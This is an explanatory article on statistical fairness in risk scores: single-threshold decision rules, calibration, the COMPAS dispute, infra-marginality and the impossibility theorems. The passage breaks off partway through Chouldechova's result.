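# One risk threshold for everyone: a fairness criterion and its relation to calibration and equal treatment under law

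## What are risk scores, thresholds and calibration?

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely it is that, for example, a defendant will commit an offence after release, a borrower will default or a patient has a disease. Judges, lenders and doctors use these scores to help decide whom to detain, whom to refuse credit and whom to send for more tests. Average risk often differs between racial groups, or between men and women, so these decisions fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Since about 2016, computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have argued over which of these differences are unfair.

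One view is that the decision-maker should apply the same cut-off to everyone's true probability of the outcome, regardless of group. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend a similar policy of estimating risk as accurately as possible, then treating similarly risky people similarly. They think this is often the right policy, though not always. Proponents of rival views want some statistic to be equal across groups, such as the share of each group that a court detains or the share of harmless people in each group that it detains. Calibration is a requirement on the scores themselves, but people easily confuse it with the single cut-off.

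### Outcome, features and true risk

The *outcome*, written Y, equals 1 if the event the decision-maker wants to predict happens and 0 if it does not. For a defendant awaiting trial, the event might be committing a violent crime if released. Nobody observes what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released. For defendants who are released, court records usually show arrests, which are an imperfect stand-in for crimes.

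*Features*, written X, are whatever the decision-maker can observe about a person when deciding. For a defendant, these could be age, sex and criminal record. A lowercase x stands for one combination of features, such as a 22-year-old man with two convictions.

*True risk* is the probability of the outcome among people with the same features:

r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x)

Suppose a court knows only each defendant's age and number of convictions. If 30 in every 100 of the 22-year-olds with two convictions would commit a violent crime on release, then each of them has a true risk of 30%. The word "true" can mislead, because thirty of the hundred would offend and seventy would not, and the court has no way to tell them apart. The model in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also assumes that people with identical features may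 behave differently in ways the decision procedure cannot detect. True risk therefore depends on which features the court knows. If it also knew which defendants used drugs, it could split the hundred into two groups whose true risks would probably differ.

A *risk score*, s(x), is an estimate of true risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that a score may be only loosely related to true risk. For example, if a county's scoring sheet counts convictions and ignores age, a 22-year-old and a 60-year-old with two convictions each receive the same score, though the 60-year-old's true risk may be much lower. A score also need not be a probability, and many tools produce a rank from 1 to 10.

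### From a score to a decision

A *decision rule* assigns an action to every combination of features. For example, "Detain anyone with a previous violent conviction" is a decision rule that a court can follow without a score.

A *threshold* is a cut-off, t, on a score. A bank that refuses every applicant whose estimated chance of default is 15% or more follows a threshold rule with t = 15%. Under the stricter *single-threshold rule*, the decision-maker acts exactly when true risk, r(x), is at or above t, and t is the same for everyone. A court would depart from a common cut-off if it detained white defendants who scored above 4 but black defendants only if they scored above 6, an example of race-specific thresholds from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017). The level of t depends on how the decision-maker weighs the harm of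 a detention against the harm of the crime it might prevent.

A score estimates a fact, and a statistician can check scores against what later happens. A decision differs from a score partly because it also depends on what the decision-maker values. Two judges may agree that a defendant's risk is 30% but disagree about releasing him, even if neither has made a mistake about the evidence.

In practice, a person usually considers the score and then decides the outcome of the case. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, describes how Paul Zilly was sentenced in Wisconsin in February 2013 for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail and the defence had accepted a deal. The judge saw that a scoring tool called COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for future violence, overturned the deal and imposed two years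 in state prison. Later that year, the tool's creator testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Zilly's score had not changed, but the judge cut the term to 18 months, which he thought he would probably have given without the score.

Some fairness criteria, such as calibration, apply to scores. Others, such as equal detention rates and equal rates of mistaken detention, apply to decisions. Calculating either of these rates from a list of scores requires choosing a cut-off first.

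### Base rates, false positives and calibration

A clinic has 100 patients, 10 of whom have a tumour. The *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 10%. The doctors order biopsies for 15 patients, 6 with a tumour and 9 without. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the decision-maker selects. Here it is 9 out of 90, or 10%. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the decision-maker does not select. Here it is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

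It is easy to miscalculate the false positive rate by dividing by the wrong total. The rate here is 10%, the chance that a healthy patient will have an unnecessary biopsy. Nine of the 15 biopsies were unnecessary, but that 60% is the chance that a patient already scheduled for a biopsy doesn't need it. Specialists make this mistake too. *Algorithmic Fairness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the false positive rate with the people flagged as the denominator, rather than the people without the outcome.

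*Calibration within groups* requires scores to match observed frequencies in each group separately. Of the people in any group who receive the score s, a fraction s must have the outcome:

Pr(Y = 1 | s(X) = s, group = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

If a test is calibrated within each sex and gives 200 women and 50 men a 20% probability of disease, then 40 of the women and 10 of the men should turn out to have it. Calibration without regard to groups has long been used to judge forecasts, and Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) point out in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* that it is not in itself a fairness concept. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if scores are not calibrated within each group, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently. If 10% of the women and 30% of the men with a score of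 20% had the disease, a sensible doctor would start to consider the patient's sex when interpreting the score.

A weaker condition, *sufficiency*, requires only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group, even if that rate differs from the score. If 35% of the women and 35% of the men with a score of 20% have the disease, sufficiency holds but calibration fails. When a tool scores people from 1 to 10, one can directly check sufficiency but not calibration, because a score of 7 is not a percentage. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Corbett-Davies and Goel, for instance, call sufficiency "calibration".

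*Predictive parity* applies sufficiency to a yes-or-no decision. The outcome must be equally common across groups among the people selected, and equally common across groups among those not selected. At the clinic, 6 of the 15 patients sent for a biopsy (40%) had a tumour, as did 4 of the other 85 (about 5%). Predictive parity would require each of these proportions to be the same for men and women.

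### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

Most of these terms became familiar outside statistics through a dispute about COMPAS, a product that Northpointe sold to courts and prison services across the United States. The name stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions.

The tool uses answers to 137 questions, none of them about race. The defendant answers each question or an official fills it in from criminal records. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

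In May 2016 ProPublica published its investigation of the scores defendants in Broward County, Florida, received in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters matched the scores to public records and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The counts below come from ProPublica's technical companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

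| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the tool had rated 805 of 1,795 black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants as higher risk. These are false positive rates of 45% and 23%. The false negative rate was lower for black defendants (28%) than for white defendants (48%). ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

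Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion. It argued that the scores predicted equally well for both groups, comparing people with the same rating instead of people with the same outcome. Among defendants with a higher-risk rating, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest. ProPublica accepted in its reply that the figure was about 60% for both groups but stood by its finding, arguing that things look different to a defendant whom the tool has wrongly marked as a future criminal.

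Both sides calculated correctly from the same table, but they used different denominators, and that choice changes which group has the higher error rate. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest. Northpointe's parity was only approximate, since 35% of black and 29% of white defendants with a low rating had a new arrest. The rates are closer at some individual scores. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016), a newspaper article published that October, reported that 60% of white and 61% of black defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

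ProPublica's false positives were defendants with no new arrest who had been rated medium or high risk, which does not mean they were detained. The reporters chose to draw the line between scores of 4 and 5 because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. When they counted only scores of 8 and above, black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as their white counterparts to be rated that high, compared with about twice as likely when the line was between 4 and 5.

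The base rates in these data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues soon proved that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can be both calibrated within groups and balanced in its errors in the way ProPublica's complaint implied. Because this result applies to any risk score, the dispute about one product became a general question about what fairness requires.

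### Two groups of one hundred defendants

In the Broward data, the scores are imperfect estimates of true risk, and arrests stand in for crimes. An invented case without either problem makes the effect of a threshold easier to see.

Groups A and B have 100 defendants each. The court knows every defendant's true risk of committing a violent offence if released, and uses that figure as the score. It detains everyone whose risk is 25% or more.

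| True risk | Defendants in A | Would offend | Defendants in B | Would offend | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 30 | 3 | Release |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 40 | 12 | Detain |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 30 | 18 | Detain |
| All | 100 | 21 | 100 | 33 | |

The number of defendants who would offend at each score is the number with that score multiplied by their risk, treated as exact for simplicity. The overall base rate is 21% in A and 33% in B. The scores are calibrated within groups because each score is the true risk. For example, among defendants with a score of 30%, 9 of 30 in A and 12 of 40 in B would offend, which is 30% in each group.

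The groups differ in their *risk distribution*, the way true risk is spread among their members. Most people in A have a risk of 10%, while B has more people at 30% and three times as many at 60%. The court therefore detains 40 people from A and 70 from B, although in both groups it detains defendants with a risk of 30% and releases those with a risk of 10%. Nobody's risk lies between 10% and 30%, so the court would detain the same 110 people if it replaced the 25% threshold with any other above 10% and no higher than 30%.

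## What does one threshold on true risk require?

Written as a formula, the single-threshold rule is:

d(x) = 1 if r(x) ≥ t, and d(x) = 0 if r(x) < t

A decision of 1 means acting, for example detaining the defendant or refusing the loan, and 0 means not acting. The features x may include race or sex, which may then affect r(x) but cannot change t.

This definition uses no group averages, so we can check a court's decision about one defendant with only his true risk and the court's threshold t. Checking statistical parity (equal selection rates across groups) or equal false positive rates requires figures for whole groups.

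### Two ways to break the rule

The cut-off must be the same for everyone, and it must apply to true risk. A court can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

A court with race-specific thresholds breaks the one-threshold rule even if it uses true risk. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, the thresholds are 10% for white defendants and 20% for black defendants, so a white defendant with a 15% risk is jailed and a black defendant with the same risk is released. A court can also have unequal thresholds without stating them. If a judge sets bail for everyone whose risk is 30% and only some of them can pay, defendants with money in effect face a higher threshold than defendants without it. Deciding borderline cases by coin toss also breaks the rule, because people with the same risk then get different decisions.

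The county scoring sheet that ignores age has the opposite fault. If the court detains everyone with two or more convictions, the cut-off is the same for all but is not a cut-off on true risk, because the court has each defendant's age on file and does not use it. A court with no record of anyone's age would not break the rule by leaving age out. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an extreme case, the score s(x) = 1 − r(x). A court that detained everyone above one cut-off on this score would jail the safest defendants and release the most dangerous.

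Scoring people by their percentile within their group is a less obvious violation. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a proposal to give a black defendant who is riskier than 90% of black defendants the same score as a white defendant who is riskier than 90% of white defendants. A court that uses a single cut-off on these scores detains the same share of each group, but it applies different cut-offs on true risk. In the invented groups of the previous section, suppose the court detains the riskiest 30 people in each. In B, these are the 30 people with a risk of 60%. In A, only 10 people have that risk, so the court also detains 20 people whose risk is 30%, while everyone in B with that risk goes free.

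The United States Employment Service began scoring job applicants this way in 1981, ranking each by percentile within his or her own ethnic group, as Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. Critics called it "race-norming", and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

### Deriving the threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the threshold t from the values of the four possible combinations of decision and outcome. In their symbols, the first digit stands for the decision and the second for the outcome.

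| | Would not offend (Y = 0) | Would offend (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Release (0) | benefit b00 | cost c01 |
| Detain (1) | cost c10 | benefit b11 |

All four numbers are zero or more. The court does not know which column a defendant belongs in, but it knows his risk, r. The expected value of releasing him is

u(0) = b00(1 − r) − c01·r = b00 − (b00 + c01)r

and the expected value of detaining him is

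u(1) = b11·r − c10(1 − r) = −c10 + (b11 + c10)r

As r rises, u(0) falls in a straight line and u(1) rises in a straight line, so they cross only once. That is why the best policy is a cut-off, and not, for instance, a band of risks in the middle. Detention is at least as good as release when u(1) ≥ u(0). Moving the terms with r to one side gives

(b00 + b11 + c01 + c10)r ≥ b00 + c10

and therefore r ≥ t, where

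t = (b00 + c10) / (b00 + b11 + c01 + c10)

The top of the fraction is the good of releasing a harmless defendant plus the harm of jailing him. The bottom is that sum plus what the court has at stake if the defendant is dangerous. A court that cares more about harmless defendants therefore has a higher threshold.

Few courts could put figures on all four quantities. For pretrial detention, Corbett-Davies and Goel reduce them to two: the cost of a detention, c_det, and the benefit of a prevented crime, b_crime. Release is the baseline, so b00 and c01 are both zero. Jailing a harmless person costs c_det. Jailing someone who would have offended prevents a crime but still costs a detention, so b11 = b_crime − c_det. Substituting these values gives

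t = c_det / (b_crime − c_det + c_det) = c_det / b_crime

If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of a detention, the threshold is 50%. A threshold of 25% means that the benefit is four times the harm. Suppose a detention does 1 unit of harm and preventing a crime brings 4 units of benefit. Detaining someone with a risk of 10% then has an expected benefit of 0.4, which is less than the harm. The expected benefit is 1.2 at a risk of 30% and 2.4 at 60%, so detention is worthwhile in both cases. At exactly 25%, benefit and harm are equal, and detaining the person is only a convention.

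In the two invented groups, a court with this threshold detains 110 people and prevents 45 offences, a net gain of 180 − 110 = 70. If it detained only the 40 people with a risk of 60%, it would prevent 24 offences and gain 56. If it detained all 200, it would prevent 54 and gain only 16.

The four-to-one ratio is less cautious than it may sound. Of every four people with a risk of 25%, only one would offend, so this court is willing to jail three harmless people to stop one violent offence.

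### What the derivation assumes

The formula gives the same t for everyone only under certain assumptions:

- The stakes are equal for everyone. All violent crimes do the same harm, and jailing a parent of small children costs no more than jailing someone who lives alone.
- The decision-maker is risk-neutral, which means caring only about the average result. A certain loss of 1 is then exactly as bad as a 25% chance of losing 4.
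- Decisions do not affect one another. The value of detaining one defendant, or of admitting one student, does not depend on what happens to the rest.
- There is no cap on numbers. The jail has room for everyone at or above t, and the bank has money for every borrower below it.

The derivation also takes for granted that the court knows r(x), or has a score that equals it.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues explicitly assume equal stakes. They say they could relax this assumption without much effect on their formal results, but that individual costs and benefits are often hard to estimate. This difficulty is a practical reason to use one figure, but it isn't evidence that the costs are equal. If the costs differ between groups, the same formula gives a different t for each group.

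A limit on how many people can be detained is easier to reconcile with a common threshold. A court with 40 cells could raise its threshold t to 60% for everyone, though t would then reflect the size of the jail rather than the harm of detention.

Someone can also think a common cut-off is fair without accepting any of these assumptions. The assumptions are needed to show that a common cut-off produces the best results, but a court can apply the same t to everyone for other reasons or for no reason.

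### From Becker to employment tests

The economist Gary Becker, in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), treated discrimination as a taste that people pay to indulge. Suppose a bank makes money on any loan with a default risk below 15%, but refuses black applicants whose risk is 10% or more. It gives up the profit it would have made on black applicants with a 12% risk, so its unequal cut-offs leave it worse off by its own standards.

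Becker's account of discrimination did not require prejudice. Corbett-Davies and Goel quote his remark that an employer may turn workers away "because he is ignorant of their true efficiency", although some later economists have reserved the term for intentional discrimination. On Becker's broader reading, the employer loses out either by holding some groups to a stricter standard or by misjudging their members, which correspond to the two ways of breaking the single-threshold rule.

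Economists distinguish this from *statistical discrimination*, in which a decision-maker uses group membership to predict better. Car insurers that charge men more because men have more accidents give up no profit by doing so. The single-threshold rule allows this kind of discrimination, so it does not help a careful male driver who objects to paying for other men's accidents.

Psychologists came to the problem through hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by larger employers, and people immediately asked whether aptitude tests broke the new law. In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal probabilities of success in a job unequal probabilities of getting it. This definition is close to the single-threshold rule but weaker, because an employer could satisfy it by hiring only the applicants least likely to succeed, provided that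 he treated applicants with the same probability of success alike. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Guion also recognized that in practice an employer can observe whether someone succeeds after being hired, but never the probability of success.

In 1971, Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass turned Guion's idea into a working procedure, now known as the equal risk model. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, explains it with an employer who will hire anyone with at least a 70% chance of performing satisfactorily. A test predicts each applicant's performance, but the predictions may be less accurate in one group than in the other. Suppose satisfactory performance means at least 60 points, and the standard error of the predictions is 10 points in group A and 20 in group B. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an applicant has roughly a 70% chance when the prediction is half a standard error above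 60. The employer should therefore require a prediction of 65 in A and 70 in B.

So two cut-offs on a score can be equivalent to a single cut-off on the true probability. If the employer instead used a cut-off of 67 for both groups, it would accept a 64% chance of success from applicants in B but require 76% from applicants in A.

Cole called this "the employer's model", because the employer chooses how much risk to accept. She also objected that poor prediction in a group reduces its members' chances of selection. In the example, applicants from B need a higher prediction only because the test is worse at predicting how they will perform. This disadvantages them, but only because the employer requires a high chance of success. If he accepted a 30% chance, the cut-offs would be 55 in A and 50 in B, and the test's lower accuracy for B would help applicants from that group. Cole preferred a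 standard under which applicants who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group.

Others mistook the equal risk model for predictive parity. *A comparison of three models for determining test fairness* (Lewis, 1978) says Einhorn and Bass required that the people selected succeed equally often in each group. Einhorn and Bass's condition concerns a person exactly at the cut-off, not the average of everyone past it. In the invented court, one threshold applies to everyone, yet 38% of the people detained from A would have offended, compared with 43% of those from B. Robert Linn had apparently made the same misattribution in 1973, and Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick pointed it out in 1976.

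Petersen and Novick's 1976 review of competing definitions of fair selection showed that a definition could contradict itself when restated in terms of failure and rejection. Robert Thorndike had proposed in 1971 that employers select from each group in proportion to its success rate. Suppose that half of one group would succeed and 80% of another, and that the employer hires 25% and 40% of them. Both groups have one hire for every two people who would succeed, as Thorndike requires. But in the first group the employer rejects 75% when 50% would fail, or 1.5 rejections per failure, and in the second he rejects 60% when 20% would fail, or 3 per failure. A later paper, *Definition and measurement of selection bias*, explains that the inconsistency arises because the shares accepted and rejected must add up to 100%, so equalizing the ratio of hires to successes usually makes the ratio of rejections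 to failures unequal.

The equal risk model doesn't have this problem, since two applicants with the same chance of success also have the same chance of failure. Hutchinson and Mitchell found a mistake in Petersen and Novick's case against another criterion, equal error rates. Petersen and Novick wrongly thought that criterion would require equal base rates.

Petersen and Novick wanted to replace parity between groups with expected utility. Raju, Steinhaus and colleagues set out a version of this approach in *A Logistic Regression Model for Personnel Selection*. The employer assigns a value to hiring or rejecting someone who would succeed or fail, then chooses the cut-offs that give the highest expected total. If the benefit of a good hire equals the harm of a bad one, and rejections have a value of zero, the cut-off is a 50% chance of success. If the values and the relation between test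 scores and success are the same for both groups, so are the cut-offs. The employer may then hire a smaller share of one group. Raju and colleagues point out that the employer can avoid this by assigning different values to the two groups, and Novick and Petersen saw "high social utility" in reducing disadvantage. Expected utility therefore leads to a single threshold only if someone decides that the stakes are equal for both groups.

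Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness largely stopped after 1976. When computer scientists took up the subject again, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) returned to expected utility. They valued a decision rule at

E[d(X)(r(X) − c)]

where E denotes the average over all defendants and c is the cost of a detention measured in prevented crimes, the same ratio as c_det / b_crime. Each detention adds r − c to the total, which is positive only if the defendant's risk is above c, so a court does best with a single threshold at c unless some further constraint binds it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues presented this as a way to maximise public safety that also met "one important understanding of equality", and set it against other definitions of fairness with which it conflicts. A year later Corbett-Davies and Goel went further and argued that those other definitions were poor measures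 of fairness in the first place. They observed that threshold rules had received little attention from researchers, although people who build risk tools had long used them.

### What makes two cases alike

"Treat like cases alike" is of little use without a definition of "alike." Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that algorithms treat similar individuals similarly, but Corbett-Davies and Goel complain that they left similarity undefined. The single-threshold rule defines it as equal true risk. If a 20-year-old woman with four convictions and a 45-year-old man with one both have a risk of 30%, the court must detain both or neither. It may consider a hard childhood only to the extent that it changes the risk.

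That definition is only as good as the outcome used to measure risk. A defendant may be very likely to miss his court date and very unlikely to hurt anyone, so whether he resembles another defendant depends on which event the court is trying to prevent. The choice of outcome can also favour one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that black and white Americans who commit the same minor drug offence often face different chances of arrest. If the outcome is any new arrest, two people who behave identically can have different risks, and a court could jail one and release the other while following the rule.

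The level of t is just as open, and statistics cannot settle which level is right. In the invented groups, the court detains all 200 defendants at a threshold of 5%, 40 people from A and 70 from B at 25%, and 10 from A and 30 from B at 50%. B's detention rate equals A's at 5%, but is 1.75 times as high at 25% and three times as high at 50%, although the court applies the same threshold to both groups each time.

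The threshold also depends on whose costs go into the formula. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the best lending threshold for a bank may not be the best one for society, and Cole makes a similar complaint about employers. A bank that ignores the harm of refusal to applicants will set a lower t, and refuse more people, than a regulator who counts that harm.

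## Why do groups fare differently under one threshold?

The hypothetical court described earlier detains everyone whose true risk is 25% or more. It treats people with the same risk identically, regardless of group, but its results for the two groups differ greatly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, of everyone | 40 of 100 (40%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Detained, of those who would not offend (false positive rate) | 25 of 79 (31.6%) | 40 of 67 (59.7%) |
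| Released, of those who would offend (false negative rate) | 6 of 21 (28.6%) | 3 of 33 (9.1%) |
| Would offend, of those detained | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 30 of 70 (42.9%) |

A harmless member of B is almost twice as likely to go to jail as a harmless member of A. ProPublica found a similar ratio in Broward County. But the court in this example knows everyone's true risk and uses one threshold, so neither inaccurate scores nor a double standard can explain the gap.

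The groups fare differently because harmless people in B more often resemble dangerous ones. Of the 79 harmless people in A, 54 have a risk of 10%, and the court releases them. Only 27 of the 67 harmless people in B have a risk that low. The other 40 have a risk of 30% or 60%, and the court cannot observe any difference between them and the people at the same risk who would offend.

### Infra-marginality

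Economists call a person right at the cut-off *marginal*. The false positive rate and the share of detainees who would offend are averages that also include people far from the cut-off. Such averages do not show where the cut-off lies, a problem called *infra-marginality*. In both groups, the least risky detainees have a risk of 30%, but they make up 30 of the 40 detainees in A and only 40 of the 70 in B. The rest of B's detainees have a risk of 60%, which raises the group's average.

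The court is neither harsher nor more lenient on B, because it applies the same risk threshold to both groups. Someone who saw only the table could think it harsher, since it jails more of B's harmless members. The table could also suggest leniency, because detainees from B offend more often, as if the court had waited for stronger evidence before jailing them.

The rates can also change when the court does nothing differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start enforcing low-level drug laws, mostly against black people who pose little risk of violence. Suppose this brings another 100 people from B before the invented court, each with a risk of 10%, and the court releases them all. B's false positive rate drops from 59.7% to 25.5% (40 of 157), below A's, and its detention rate from 70% to 35%. Both rates fall even though the same 70 people are in jail and another 100 have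 been arrested.

Raising the threshold doesn't close the gap either. At 50%, the court jails 4 of the 79 harmless people in A (5.1%) and 12 of the 67 in B (17.9%). It jails fewer harmless people in both groups than before, but B's rate is now 3.5 times A's, up from 1.9 times.

The differences between A and B depend on how risk is distributed within each group, as well as on the base rates, which are 21% in A and 33% in B. Suppose a group C has 90 people at a risk of 20% and 10 people at 30%. Its base rate is 21%, the same as A's. At a threshold of 25%, the court detains 10 people from C and 40 from A, and the false positive rates are 8.9% and 31.6%. At a threshold of 15%, it would detain all 100 people from C and still only 40 from A. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two simulated populations that have the same average risk. The population with more people at high risk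 has higher detention and false positive rates.

A score can also produce more false positives in one group even when it tells people apart about equally well in both. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested this on the Broward data with a measure called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. A coin toss would achieve 0.50. Their model's AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, although black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. They then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse by pooling low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, and by then the black defendants above the threshold were no longer the riskiest ones.

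### What equal rates would require

A court that wants equal rates has to give up the common threshold, at least if it also wants to prevent as much crime as it can. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved this in 2017 by comparing the best possible decision rules under different constraints. As before, a rule is worth the crimes it prevents minus c for each detention, where c is the harm of a detention measured in crimes. Their Theorem 3.2 covers four cases:

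- With no fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c.
- Under statistical parity, the best rule has a separate threshold for each group.
- Under equal false positive rates, the best rule also has a separate threshold for each group, usually at different levels from those for statistical parity.
- Under *conditional statistical parity*, which requires equal detention rates among people who match on some "legitimate" factor such as previous convictions, the best threshold depends on both the group and that factor.

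The theorem assumes that risks are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, without clumps of people at exactly the same risk. This means the court can reach any detention rate it wants by choosing the right threshold. In the invented groups, many people have the same risk, so the court would sometimes have to draw lots among them to reach the rate it wants.

The first case follows from the formula in the previous section, since each detention adds r − c to the total. Under statistical parity, the court must jail the same share of each group. It then prevents the most crime by jailing the riskiest people in each group, which amounts to a cut-off within each group.

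When a court must equalise false positive rates across groups, the best rule has a risk cut-off within each group. Suppose a court meets that constraint without using a cut-off in one group, so that it jails some low-risk members and releases some high-risk ones. It could release 20 people with a 10% risk of offending, 18 of whom are harmless, and instead jail 45 people with a 60% risk, 18 of whom are also harmless. The group's false positive rate would not change, so it would still match the other group's. The 20 detentions prevented 2 offences, and the 45 would prevent 27. The court would prevent 25 more offences with 25 more detentions, which is a gain because a detention does less harm than a crime. A court can make the same kind of swap whenever it departs from a cut-off within a group.

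Suppose the constraint requires the invented court to fill its 110 places with 55 people from each group. From A it takes the 10 people at 60%, the 30 at 30% and 15 of those at 10%, who would be expected to commit 6 + 9 + 1.5 = 16.5 offences. From B it takes the 30 people at 60% and 25 of the 40 at 30%, who would be expected to commit 18 + 7.5 = 25.5. The court now prevents 42 expected offences instead of 45, because it jails 15 people in A with a 10% risk and releases 15 people in B with a 30% risk.

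It also has not equalized the false positive rates, which are now 48.7% in group A and 44.0% in group B. To equalize them, it would need to jail about 53 people from A and 57 from B, which would prevent about 42.4 offences.

Under statistical parity, a court could also change how many people it detains. If detaining one person counts as a quarter of the harm of a crime, the court would do best to detain 40 people from each group. This would prevent 36 offences, for a net gain of 64 on the scale used earlier, compared with 70 under the single threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that the best rules have the same form whether the court chooses the number of detainees or has to fill a fixed number of places.

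The group thresholds could in principle be equal, but they almost never are. Corbett-Davies and Goel proved this in a 2023 revision of their paper, written with three more authors. For almost every set of risk distributions, in a precise mathematical sense, no utility-maximizing rule achieves statistical parity or equal false positive rates. The rates would match only by coincidence, and even a slight change in either group's distribution would make them differ.

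The main example is screening for diabetes, based on survey data from about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have the disease. If doctors test everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the figures are 79% and 67%. To test 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and doctors would test some white Americans whose risk is too low to justify it.

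Nobody gains from equal rates in that example, because the same patient bears the burden of the test and gets the benefit of treatment. With detention, the benefit and the harm go to different people. If the court releases more people from B, they gain their freedom, and any harm falls on the people they attack. That leaves more room to argue about whether the gap is unfair.

### The Broward County estimates

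Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated these losses with data that ProPublica collected. They kept 3,377 black and white defendants who either were arrested for a violent crime within two years of their COMPAS score or spent two years out of custody without such an arrest. Because COMPAS scores are coarse and were not designed specifically for Broward County, they trained their own model on every available feature except race. Its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS, and adding race did not improve it.

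The researchers then compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rates medium or high risk. For each fairness constraint, they used 70% of the data to find the thresholds that prevented the most crime, then tested those thresholds on the other 30%. They averaged the results over 100 random splits. A single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no new violent arrest, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

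| Constraint | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

An increase of 9% means nine extra violent crimes for every hundred under a single threshold. The increases come from changing who is jailed, since the total number in jail stays the same. The last row depends heavily on which factors count as legitimate, and here the only one was the number of previous convictions, grouped into four bands. If every feature had counted as legitimate, the constraint would have had no effect, and violent crime would not have increased.

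The estimates are based on arrests, so they don't measure how many violent crimes the defendants committed, and part of the gap in measured risk may come from differences in policing. The two-year window is also longer than most defendants wait for trial, so some of the crimes the study counts as preventable would have happened after the trial, whatever the judge decided about bail. And the calculation covers only immediate effects. If people lose their jobs because they were jailed and become more likely to offend later, the 9%, 7% and 4% figures don't include that harm. The study makes a good case that the constraints lead to some preventable crime when risk is measured this way, but its percentages are not forecasts of what would happen in a county.

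### The impossibility results

Theorem 3.2 concerns the conflict between a single threshold and equal rates. Two other results from about the same time concern conflicts between different fairness criteria, and these hold whether or not the decision-maker is trying to prevent crime.

Kleinberg and colleagues consider three requirements for a risk score. The first is calibration within groups. The other two are that both groups have the same average score among people without the outcome ("balance for the negative class") and among people with it ("balance for the positive class"). They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

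The core of the proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. Let p be the group's base rate, x the average score of its harmless members and y the average score of the rest. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p

For A, with p = 0.21, this becomes x = 0.27(1 − y). For B, with p = 0.33, it becomes x = 0.49(1 − y). Balance requires the same x and y in both groups, but the two lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where every harmless person has a score of 0 and everyone who would offend has a score of 1. In the example, harmless people average 18% in A and 27% in B, while those who would offend average 33% and 45%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score nearly meets all three requirements, either the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect.

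Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Write PPV for the share of the people selected who have the outcome, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. A group of N people contains pN who have the outcome, and the decision-maker selects pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each of these, he also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV people without the outcome. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not have it gives

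FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

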